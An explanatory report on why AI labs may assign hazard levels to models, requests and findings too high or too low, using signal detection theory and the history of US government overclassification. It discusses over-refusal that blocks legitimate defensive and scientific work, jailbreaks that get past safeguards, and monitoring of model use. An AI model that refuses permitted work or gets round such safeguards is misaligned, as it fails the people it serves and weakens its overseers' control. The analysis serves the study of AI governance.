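# Incentives to misclassify hazard levels when AI labs tier dangerous information

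## What do AI labs sort by danger, and who assigns the level?

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, sort some of what they make and learn by how dangerous it could be. A lab may rate a new model as able to help with weapons or cyberattacks, treat a user's question as too hazardous to answer, or score a reported weakness by the harm it could cause. The rating affects who may use the model, what protections the lab puts around it and how much the lab publishes. Usually the lab assigns the rating itself and has a stake in the result. Officials who classify their own agency's documents as secret have long been in a similar position, as have credit-rating agencies paid by the issuers of the bonds they rate.

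Designation means both the act of assigning a hazard level and the level itself. The designator is the person or body that assigns the level.

### Models, requests and findings

A model's danger level concerns what the model can do. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to get that label.

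Labs also designate single requests and the outputs that would answer them. Software makes the immediate designation, through the model's own training and through classifiers, which are separate programs that scan for signs of misuse. Astra should refuse a request for a working attack on a well-defended system. Some people try to get around such refusals with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of this material is dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A request to find the flaw in a piece of code can read the same whether it comes from the code's maintainer or from a thief.

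Finally, labs label findings about a model, such as test results and outsiders' reports of jailbreaks. Jailbreak reports get a severity rating, and in September 2026 OpenAI was still working with industry partners to define a common rating system. For test results, the lab has to decide how much outsiders may read. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of its *Risk Report* (2026) before publishing it in August. Under its own policy, Anthropic may redact material to protect public safety or trade secrets.

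An error in the first kind of label can spread to the others. If a lab wrongly believes that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, it will consider a jailbreak of that model trivial, along with any test result that is evidence against its belief.

### From threshold to access tier

A model's level starts from a capability threshold, a written description of what a model must be able to do to be placed at that level. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy behind the Astra designation, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and build, without human intervention, working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is to devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only the general goal.

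OpenAI then tested Astra against that description. The model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark for building attacks from known flaws. Because published flaws may have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second benchmark from 20 high-severity flaws disclosed more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered and used two flaws that were not in the test. In sessions led by human experts, it built a chain of exploits that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file. On a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to gain full control from an ordinary account.

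Someone still has to judge whether results like these meet the threshold's wording. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends the safeguards a model needs. The company's top leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stated only that it could not rule out Critical capability for Astra. It made the firm designation three and a half weeks later.

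Safeguards are the measures a level requires, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy). A high designation burdens a lab even before any customer uses the model. The provisional August finding was enough to bring some safeguards into force. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company applied its strictest security rules to all work involving Astra and began to monitor every use of the model with tools, including use inside the company. It estimated the monitoring overhead at roughly 20 percent of the computing power being monitored, and a significant number of workloads stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems.

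Finally, an access tier is a group of users allowed a given set of capabilities, usually after the lab has checked their identity or purpose. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, as it announced in its *Safety overview* (2026), but kept the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of "alpha testers". A programme called Daybreak Blue was to extend those functions to more defenders afterwards. Fortune (2026) reported that the alpha testers included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

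Anthropic and Google DeepMind follow roughly the same sequence, with different levels and different people in charge. Anthropic's policy has changed the most. The original version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, tied each capability level to a package of required protections called an AI Safety Level, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the next package in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the term "AI Safety Level" only for protections already in place. It separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two levels, plus "alert thresholds" set slightly below the upper one as an early warning.

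| Framework | Levels | What a level triggers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | High: significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. Critical: opens a new route with no ready precedent | High: security controls, and safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership decides, a board committee oversees |
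| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Four thresholds: known types of chemical or biological weapon; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Planned protections for each threshold, with the reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case leans heavily on risks that other developers' AI already poses |
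| Google, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Tracked Capability Level: significant harm. Critical Capability Level: severe harm | Protections and a review of the remaining risk; at the Critical level also a written safety case | "The appropriate governance function", which Google does not name |

The same label can mean different things at different companies. Google's Critical level for cyberattacks covers a model that helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". That is closer to OpenAI's High level than to its Critical level. The table will also soon be out of date, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework.

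### What the lab gets to choose

The lab defines its own thresholds. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and its threshold for novel weapons in May. Under the July wording, steady or slowing AI progress does not cross the automated research threshold, even if Anthropic estimates that progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. Anthropic logged and explained the change, so readers can follow what happened, and it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But nobody outside the company's own governance had to approve the change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with the power to elect directors.

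Labs are just as free to choose their tests. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI's document gives no details of the capability tests. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, and it now makes a broader argument about how far a model is from the threshold. Its reason was that fixed tests can miss new risks or trip too early. That is reasonable, but the change also gives the designator more discretion. Results also depend on how hard the testers try. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out makes a model look weaker than it is, though Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low.

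Even good results require interpretation. Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of a threshold for automated research, but added that ruling the threshold out now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Google likewise expects "some level of subjective analysis" in its assessments. The level a lab assigns also depends a good deal on the burden of proof. OpenAI tightened its safeguards in August because it could not rule out the Critical level. A lab that requires positive proof would have kept the lower level on the same evidence.

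Labs also decide when to assess their models. Google assesses a new model before its first outside release, then decides whether later versions have changed enough to need another full assessment. It may skip the assessment for a small private release if its governance function accepts the risk. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google may update the threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the Critical level. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had rushed the work.

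The people who exercise this discretion all work for the lab, which can reorganise them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for its risk assessments in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists. Rules for rewriting the policy are also standard across the industry. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, which evaluates AI models, found them in 12 companies' policies.

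The designation can even determine whether an outsider reviews it. Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold, but Anthropic itself decides whether the model has crossed it. The trust can request a review in other cases, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each developer writes its own. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and with European rules. In it, OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework may use different definitions of catastrophic risk. Anthropic also handles SB 53 in a separate compliance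 framework. So it is not obvious that a lab that broke its better-known policy would have broken the law.

### Levels that are too high or too low

Over-designation is assigning a higher hazard level than the facts warrant, and under-designation is assigning a lower one. For single items, the plainer terms are "false alarm" for a safe item labelled hazardous and "miss" for a hazardous item labelled safe.

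A wrong level may be an honest error that has nothing to do with the designator's interests, for example because the tests were poor or the evidence was thin. It may also come from bias, where those interests influence the judgement without any intent to mislead, as when staff under pressure to ship keep resolving doubtful results in favour of release. In deliberate gaming, the designator knows roughly what level the facts warrant but assigns another, or arranges the definition, the tests or the timing to produce the level it prefers. Outsiders will often struggle to tell these apart. A consistent pattern of errors in one direction does not prove a motive, because half-hearted testing understates what a model can do even when the tester has nothing to gain from a low score.

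Over-designation first affects people doing legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop such work, including defensive cybersecurity and tasks with no direct connection to security. When customers use the model through their own software, a task that triggers the misalignment monitor stops. A security team that loses access this way may find a flaw in its own systems later than an attacker does. Biologists and chemists face the same problem, because some people who ask how a pathogen spreads are doing ordinary science. Anthropic exempts trusted users from some of its filters, which implies that the filters sometimes interfere with legitimate research.

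Under-designation leaves a hazard without the safeguards meant for it. OpenAI's High level for biology describes a model that gives real help to someone with only basic training in making a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI uses "severe harm" to mean events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. If the lab places such a model below High, the framework's safeguards for that level don't apply. Under Google's rule, a model that reaches none of its levels counts as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment, with no review of the remaining risk. If the lab has also released the weights, it may be unable to correct the mistake, because anyone with a copy may be able to remove any safeguards the model had.

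## Why would someone assign the wrong level?

Two honest people can look at the same test results and assign different levels. Tests rarely separate hazardous items from safe ones completely, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on which mistake they would rather avoid. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s to pick faint electronic signals out of noise, shows how much the required evidence should change with the harm each mistake would do.

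Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, use mammograms to illustrate the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. A radiologist who orders follow-up whenever the chance of cancer reaches 5 percent might catch 80 percent of cancers and send 20 percent of healthy women for follow-up. If the threshold were 2 percent, the same radiologist reading the same scans would catch 95 percent of cancers but send 50 percent of healthy women for follow-up.

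### Where the cutoff should go

Suppose each item gets one score summarizing the evidence that it is hazardous. Scores for safe items average 0 and scores for hazardous items average d. Both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so d measures how well the scores separate the two groups. The designator picks a cutoff and labels every item that scores above it as hazardous.

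The best cutoff depends on three more quantities. The share of items that really are hazardous is p. F is the cost of a false alarm, meaning how much worse it is to label a safe item hazardous than to leave it alone. M is the cost of a miss, meaning how much worse it is to pass a hazardous item than to label it correctly. The cutoff c that minimises the expected cost is:

c = d/2 + (1/d) ln[(1 − p)F / (pM)]

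The first term, d/2, is the point halfway between the two averages, where a score is equally likely to come from either group. The second term moves the cutoff away from halfway. Inside the brackets, (1 − p)/p is the odds that an item is safe before anyone tests it, and F/M is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. If hazards are rare or F is large, the cutoff rises and the designator needs stronger evidence before applying the label. If M is large, the cutoff falls. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold change in F/M moves the cutoff by the same distance. Dividing by d makes the adjustment smaller when the tests are good, because the decision then depends more on the evidence and less on the costs.

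The designator should apply the label when the probability that the item is hazardous, multiplied by M, exceeds the probability that it is safe, multiplied by F. With these two bell curves, a score of x is exp(dx − d²/2) times as likely to come from a hazardous item as from a safe one. Multiplying that ratio by the prior odds of a hazard, p/(1 − p), gives the odds after testing. Setting those odds equal to F/M and solving for x gives the formula. Landy derives it this way in *Signal Detection Theory*, and Swets and colleagues credit the general rule to a 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox.

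### Three designators with the same evidence

Suppose d = 2 and p = 0.1, so the tests are decent but fallible and one item in ten is hazardous. Suppose also that a miss does society nine times as much harm as a false alarm. The 9-to-1 odds that an item is safe then exactly offset the greater harm of a miss, so the logarithm is zero and the best cutoff is halfway, at 1.0. The National Academies' *Appendix D* gives a medical screening example with the same 10 percent base rate. It treats a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm and arrives at a cutoff close to neutral.

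With everything else held fixed, designators can differ in what they privately lose from each kind of error. One designator faces blame for misses and almost none for false alarms, so the private ratio of M to F is 90. For another, applying the label is itself a burden, so the ratio is 0.9.

| Designator | M/F | Cutoff | Misses | False alarms | Items labelled, per 1,000 | Labelled items that are truly hazardous |
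|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs costs as society does | 9 | 1.0 | 16% | 16% | 227 | 37% |
| Faces blame only for misses | 90 | −0.15 | 1.6% | 56% | 602 | 16% |
| Finds the label expensive | 0.9 | 2.15 | 56% | 1.6% | 58 | 76% |

The blame-averse designator catches nearly every hazard but labels 60 percent of all items, and five out of six of those labels are wrong. The designator with the expensive label is usually right when applying it but misses more than half the hazards. By society's valuation of errors, both have the same total cost, about 80 percent higher than the first designator's. The totals match because both private ratios were chosen to be off by a factor of ten, and they would not match in general.

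Even the first designator's labels are wrong more often than right because real hazards are rare, and the problem gets far worse as they get rarer. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate that a detector of plastic explosives in luggage would catch 95 percent of bombs and wrongly flag 5 percent of bags. In ordinary use, it would have produced 5 million false alarms for each real bomb. So a high proportion of wrong labels does not by itself show that a designator is biased.

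The formula gives a testable prediction. Labels should drift up when designators are penalized only for misses, and in the extreme case where F is zero, designators minimize their penalty by labeling everything. Labels should drift down when assigning a label harms the designator. Officials who classify documents are close to the first situation, and companies rating their own products are often close to the second.

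Swets and colleagues describe such a market, in which buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high detection rate but no limit on false alarms, and manufacturers built the systems to match. Officials ended up asking whether pilots would keep responding quickly if only one alarm in twenty was real. The US Federal Aviation Administration once ordered airliners to shut down their collision-warning devices because they badly distracted pilots and controllers. This is only one example, and moderate sensor accuracy and the rarity of real dangers also contributed to the false alarms.

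Poor tests make the designator's incentives matter more. With d = 1 instead of 2, the blame-averse designator's false alarm rate rises from 56 to 96 percent. With d = 3, it falls to 23 percent. The miss rate for the designator with the expensive label changes by the same amounts. AI labs describe some of their own capability assessments as subjective, so the effect of poor tests should be taken seriously.

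A designator can also get a convenient cutoff by arguing about p, the share of items that are hazards. In the example, claiming that this share is 1 percent instead of 10 percent raises the cutoff to 2.2, slightly further than rating a miss as a tenth as harmful would. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), writing about values in science, argue that setting a threshold of evidence requires the base rate as well as values. A new kind of AI model has no long record from which to estimate a base rate, so a low guess is hard to refute.

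Often nobody states the trade-off. Scurich's *SDT project Final Report* (2022) found that aviation security officials base their decisions on implicit assumptions about how many errors of one kind are worth one of the other. Those assumptions may not be acceptable to everyone affected.

### Which way the motives push

Fear of blame can lead people to assign too high a level when missed hazards become public and false alarms do not. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. In the usual example, drug regulation, a US Food and Drug Administration official who approves a harmful drug makes a visible mistake, while patients who would have benefited from a rejected drug seldom know it. The Competitive Enterprise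 Institute's *The Danger of Too Much Caution* quotes a remark from the agency that hearings criticising its drug approvals had been too frequent to count. The institute campaigns against regulation, so its choice of example is not neutral, but the asymmetry it describes is plausible.

Blame doesn't always push levels up, though. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2009) models public-spirited officials who want to avoid criticism and therefore make decisions that keep interest groups quiet and mistakes hidden. Data from US state utility commissions fitted this model and contradicted the rival theory that industry had captured the regulators. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) shows that when supervisors rely on complaints to find errors, officials have a reason to give in to whoever might complain. A 2004 draft of Prendergast's *The Motivation and Bias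 of Bureaucrats* compares this to a shop assistant who makes random errors in giving change and whose customers report only the errors that leave them short.

Whether hazard labels err too high or too low depends on who can see the error. When a model refuses a customer's legitimate request, the customer knows and can complain, which pushes labels down. If a label hides even the existence of a document, nobody outside can object to it. A label that is too low may draw no complaints for years, until someone exploits the mistake, and then draw many at once.

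The cost of safeguards pushes designators toward lower labels, even if they fully count the harm from misses. Suppose F is 1 and M is 9, as for society, but the designator also pays a fixed price for every label. That price is added to F, the cost of a false alarm, and subtracted from M, the cost of a miss, because a designator who misses a hazard avoids paying for the label. A price of about 4.3 lowers the ratio of M to F from 9 to 0.9, and at a price of 9 the designator stops labelling anything. Some of that price may also be a cost to society, such as the computing power OpenAI spends on monitoring Astra. A fair social ratio would include that part, so the distortion comes from costs that the designator alone bears.

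Lost sales are mostly of that second kind. When customers leave a restricted model for a competitor's, the lab loses revenue, while society may lose little or nothing. This gives the lab a reason to assign a lower hazard level, especially if competitors offer something similar with fewer restrictions. The incentive is weaker if all labs restrict access at the same level, because customers can't avoid the restrictions by switching.

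Prestige usually encourages higher labels. A "Critical" rating suggests that a lab's model is powerful, and a researcher who finds a severe flaw gets more credit than one who finds a trivial one. In the formula, prestige is a reward for each label, which reduces the private cost of a false alarm. If the reward exceeds the rest of that cost, the designator does best by labelling everything. A lab may also want to be known for safe products, in which case prestige encourages lower labels.

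Commercial advantage can lead a lab to set a level too high or too low. A high level gives the lab a respectable reason to sell scarce access to selected customers, or to withhold technical details from rivals. A low level lets it get to market first. Because the more advantageous level depends on the lab's strategy at the time, this motive is difficult to test for without knowing that strategy.

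Someone who wants to hide an embarrassing result may rate its hazard too high or too low, depending on how the rating affects publication. They have a reason to rate it high if a high rating allows redaction, and low if a high rating triggers a public report or an outside review. Anthropic's rules contain both incentives, since danger to the public can justify redaction and one of its thresholds is part of the trigger for external review.

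These motives can conflict within one company. A lab might refuse too many biology questions, because each refusal does it little harm and one bad answer could make the news, and still rate the underlying model's hazard too low because an accurate rating would delay a launch. A lab's strictness about outputs is therefore weak evidence that it rates its models honestly.

People can set the wrong cutoff without having a motive to do so. Landy notes that people are bad at choosing a cutoff when one possibility is much rarer than the other. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had 254 technicians look for cracks, about half with ultrasound and half with another imaging method. Swets and colleagues report that false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100 percent. The technicians had the same specimens and the same job, so such wide differences look more like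 a lack of common standards than like gaming.

### Committees, moving thresholds and sharp boundaries

The model has one designator, but at an AI lab several people usually share the decision, and the rule for combining their views shifts the effective cutoff. Suppose two reviewers each use the cutoff of 1.0 and judge independently. If both must agree before an item gets the label, false alarms fall from 16 percent to 2.5 percent and misses rise to 29 percent. If either can impose the label, misses fall to 2.5 percent and false alarms rise to 29 percent. So a procedure that lets executives reject a safety group's recommendation for stricter treatment tends to produce lower levels, even if everyone applies the right standard. Real reviewers share test results and a boss, which makes their errors less independent and the effect smaller. But a safety group that expects to be overruled may stop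 recommending stricter treatment.

Two levels of one organisation can also use quite different cutoffs. Swets and colleagues give the example of US disability claims, where appeals succeeded in roughly two-thirds of the cases that officials had first denied. They treat this as a large change in the threshold between the two levels, though some of the gap must reflect who chooses to appeal.

The formula also takes the tests and the definition of "hazardous" as fixed, but a lab can change both. Testing less thoroughly lowers the scores of hazardous models. If weak testing cuts d from 2 to 1 while the cutoff stays at 1.0, misses rise from 16 percent to 50 percent and false alarms don't change. The lab can also move the cutoff after seeing the results. Someone who sees a score of 1.3 and then raises the cutoff to 1.5 has in effect chosen the label directly.

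Still, thresholds sometimes ought to move. Manufacturers set the cutoffs for early HIV tests when the tests were used to screen donated blood, and didn't change them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. The share of infected people ranged from about 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 at methadone clinics. Swets and colleagues calculated that, if each kind of error did the same harm in both groups, a positive result should have required evidence thousands of times stronger in the first group than in the second. *Removable Defects* (2026), a paper on when an AI system should act and when it should pass a task upward, calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant" and argues that designers must be able to adjust it as the stakes change. A change looks suspicious when it comes after a result and reverses it. A lab can avoid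 most of that suspicion by announcing the new threshold, with its reasons, before running the tests.

Another incentive arises when obligations jump at a boundary, so that a small change in behaviour produces a large change in what someone must do. Economists call such a jump a notch. Disguising an item may be worthwhile if it scores slightly above the line, but not if it scores far above. Suppose a label imposes a burden of 4 units on the designator, and lowering a score by 0.1 takes 1 unit of effort and risk. The designator will push down anything that scores less than 0.4 above the line. With the line at 1.0, the effective cutoff becomes 1.4, misses rise from 16 percent to 27 percent, and an unusual number of items land just below the boundary, with a gap above it.

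Carmakers have similarly adjusted their cars' fuel-economy ratings just enough to qualify for a lower tax or a better label. Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found this in *Car notches*, a study of the Gas Guzzler Tax, a US tax on cars with poor fuel economy, and the fuel-economy labels that every new car must carry.

The EU's AI Act sets a similar boundary. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and imposes extra duties on its developer, if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) warns that developers can make models more capable while using less computing power for training, and so may stay under the threshold. Computing power used when a model answers questions can also improve its abilities, but according to *Beyond Training* (2026), the Act attaches no obligation to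 it. The European Commission can change the threshold or itself designate a model as posing systemic risk, which limits how far developers can rely on staying below it.

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite earlier studies estimating that compliance with the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or add as much as 17 percent to development costs. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue, so firms have good reason to obey the letter of the law while arranging to fall into a category with lighter rules. The Act was still new in June 2025, when they wrote, and they had found little documented avoidance of it, so they relied on precedents such as a small 2001 Chrysler designed to count as a light truck under environmental rules.

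A notch is much harder to study in AI than in cars. Sallee and Slemrod had enough car ratings to see a pattern around each boundary, but a frontier lab rates only a few major models a year. A single model just below a threshold looks the same whether or not the lab nudged it there.

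## Why do governments classify too much?

There are far more government secrecy labels to study than AI hazard labels. US officials make tens of millions of secrecy decisions a year, and reviewers have examined them since the 1950s. The cost model predicts that these labels will drift too high. Almost everyone who has studied the system thinks this happens, though nobody has a good estimate of how often.

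### How a document becomes secret

Presidents have set most of the classification rules through executive orders since 1940. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, has three levels. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. To be classified, information must also fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence sources or weapons of mass destruction. The order doesn't explain in detail how to judge damage. According to Bruce, Beaghley and Jameson (2018), in *Secrecy in U.S. National Security*, this leads to subjective decisions that can vary even within one agency.

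An original classifier is a senior official with the authority to decide that new information needs protection. A derivative classifier is anyone with a security clearance who repeats classified information in a new document and carries over its level. In *Secrecy's End*, Hathaway reports that 1,867 original classifiers labelled about 58,500 documents in 2017. The roughly four million people with clearances made more than 49 million derivative decisions that year. Nearly all secrecy labels therefore come from people who are supposed to copy an existing level rather than choose one.

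Original classifiers write classification guides, which list what to protect, at what level and for how long. Some guides are vague, so the people who apply them often have to use their own judgment. *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (Goitein and Shapiro, 2011) quotes State Department criteria that call for classifying information about international disputes if its release might "inflame emotions", a standard that two careful people could easily apply differently.

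Several bodies can review a classification decision. Someone with authorised access to a document can formally challenge its level. A member of the public can ask the agency to review it, appeal within the agency, and then appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which is made up of senior officials from departments such as State, Defense and Justice. Only the president can override the panel when it orders a release. A requester can also sue under the Freedom of Information Act, but courts almost never overrule an agency on classification. The Information Security Oversight Office, a small part of the National Archives, inspects agencies and can order them to declassify information, but it cannot punish anyone.

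### What reviewers found

In 1956 the Coolidge Committee, a Defense Department panel, warned that overclassification "has reached serious proportions". Goitein and Shapiro list six more official reviews between 1957 and 1997 that reached similar conclusions, as did the 9/11 Commission in 2004. The Stilwell Commission's 1985 finding deserves particular weight. The defense secretary created the commission after Navy members were arrested for espionage, so its job was to find weaknesses in security, yet it still concluded that the department classified too much. However, the findings that Goitein and Shapiro quote are judgements and do not come from random samples, so they show that the complaint is old and widely shared, but not how many labels are wrong.

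For *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, read 111 recently classified documents from five offices under the secretary of defense. Its auditors questioned the classification of 29, or 26 percent. Most often, they doubted that everything marked as classified met the criteria. In other cases, a single document treated similar information in two different ways.

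Three of the offices replied about 17 of the 29 documents, and GAO got no answer about the other 12. For 13 of the 17, GAO had asked whether all the marked information needed protection. The offices conceded that the information in five was unclassified and that a sixth document should have been marked Confidential instead of Secret. The firmest figure is therefore the six documents that the offices admitted over-classifying, about 5 percent of the 111 reviewed. The 26 percent figure is the share that GAO, as an outsider, found doubtful. GAO did not choose the documents at random, so neither percentage can be applied to the whole department.

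The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, to check for over-classification. In the DoD Inspector General's *DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2013), reviewers judged 23 of 220 Defense Department documents, about 10 percent, to be misclassified or over-classified. They found some discrepancy in 70 percent, often a marking error that did not affect the classification level. A template had automatically marked one document Secret although its whole content amounted to "nothing significant to report". The Justice Department Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Implementation of and Compliance with Certain Classification Requirements* (2013) found no sign of widespread misclassification in a small sample, but it did find several documents in which officials had marked unclassified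 information as classified.

Insiders' guesses about the rate of overclassification are far higher. A senior official on President Reagan's National Security Council thought that only 10 percent of classification protected legitimate secrets. In 2004 a senior Defense Department official put overclassification at 50 percent, and the director of the oversight office put it higher.

The gap between 10 percent and 50 or 90 percent comes partly from different ideas of "too much". The Defense Department official included documents that deserved protection at a lower level. The oversight director meant information that may meet the criteria for classification but still should not be classified. The inspectors general mainly checked whether officials had followed the rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* criticised the Defense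 Department audit for examining how officials classify, when the dispute is over what they classify and why. Officials can follow every rule and still classify something harmless, because they only have to consider whether disclosure could cause damage. The rules don't require anyone to weigh that damage against the public's interest in knowing.

The Energy Department, which holds most of the government's information on nuclear weapons, had a much better record. In a second report, also called *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), GAO said that Energy's own classification office had inspected more than 12,000 documents between 2000 and 2005 and found 20 at the wrong level or in the wrong category, less than 0.2 percent. The department trained its classifiers, gave them detailed guides and carried out 34 inspections in those years.

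In some cases, the error was to classify too little. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, inspectors checked 135 new unclassified documents and found classified information about nuclear weapons in one that was in the technical library.

The department was inspecting its own classification decisions, though, and at some sites local officials had selected the documents for the inspectors. GAO could not check the inspectors' findings because it had no access to suitable nuclear experts outside the department. Weapon designs may also be easier to define in advance than harm to diplomacy. Still, the contrast with the Defense Department suggests that over-designation is not inevitable. GAO doubted the inspections' independence but still described the programme as largely successful, and the oversight office ranked it among the best in government.

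When members of the public asked agencies to review classified pages between 1996 and 2010, the agencies kept only 8 percent of the pages fully classified. In 2010, agencies released, in whole or in part, 61 percent of the pages that requesters appealed internally. The appeals panel then released, in whole or in part, 68 percent of the pages that came before it.

The panel's members come from departments that classify a great deal themselves, yet they regularly disagree with an agency about pages it has already reviewed twice, the second time on appeal. Agencies are therefore probably using a stricter standard than other well-informed officials would. This doesn't mean that two-thirds of all classified pages are wrongly classified, because requesters choose what to ask for and which refusals to contest. They often want historical documents, whose labels may have been right when officials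 applied them. A page also counts as a reversal if the panel releases only part of it.

### Why officials choose the higher level

Officials risk more by revealing a secret than by classifying too much. An official who reveals a secret can lose a clearance or a career and may face prosecution. Obama's order also allows sanctions, up to dismissal, for officials who overclassify, even through negligence, but Goitein and Shapiro found no sign that anyone had ever lost a job or the authority to classify for doing so. In 1956, the Coolidge Committee had already observed that superiors rarely criticise a subordinate for protecting too much.

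Hathaway worked at the Pentagon in 2014 and 2015 and knew of nobody in the offices around her who had faced discipline for choosing too high a level. She mentions one exception to the pressure to classify high, which is that staff who have to work with people without clearances feel pressure to classify lower, because an excessive label gets in the way.

Haste makes the imbalance worse. Hathaway had to pick a level before she began an email, because unclassified, Secret and Top Secret messages used separate computer systems. She usually had a split second to decide. It was slow to move a document to a higher system and nearly impossible to move one to a lower system. Software that fills in a level by default adds to the problem. The Defense Department's inspector general found marking or classification errors in every email it sampled and attributed them partly to default settings.

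Some overclassification would happen even if nobody were afraid or in a hurry. A document takes the level of the most sensitive item in it, so one Top Secret sentence makes a ten-page memo Top Secret. Hathaway compares this to the Bell–La Padula model, a 1970s mathematical description of computer systems with several security levels. In the model, users cannot read anything above their own clearance or move information from a higher level to a lower one. Information can therefore only stay at its level or move up, and Bell and La Padula found that everything drifted toward the top.

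The usual remedy is to mark each paragraph separately, so that someone who reuses a harmless paragraph doesn't have to give it the whole document's classification level. In 2016 the oversight office reviewed 752 classified documents and found that missing paragraph markings were the most common marking error.

Officials also have reasons to want a high label. Busy people are more likely to read a classified message, since notices about parking and lunchtime events go out on the unclassified system. A general told one expert on secrecy that anything below Top Secret wasn't worth his time. Agencies use labels against each other, too. Former intelligence officers told the Washington Post that the CIA had raised the classification level of some sensitive information to keep it from staff at the National Counterterrorism Center, which belonged to a rival office.

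Officials also classify information to conceal it from the public or from other officials. In 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission instructed staff to classify documents on radiation experiments with human subjects if the documents might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. In the 1960s the FBI labelled information from its wiretap of Martin Luther King Jr. Top Secret. The attorney general might have warned King, so the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, kept a memo about the material from him.

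Obama's order, like earlier ones, bans classification to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. But the ban depends on the official's intent, and an official can nearly always name some possible harm to security. The Defense Department's inspector general did not believe that any of the over-designation in its audit was meant to hide anything. Erwin Griswold, who had argued for the government in the Pentagon Papers case, thought embarrassment was the main concern of people who classify. Neither view settles how common concealment is, because an auditor can't determine a motive from a document, and Griswold knew best the cases that ended in a public fight. Fear and haste probably account for most of the 49 million labels, if only because few routine documents contain anything embarrassing.

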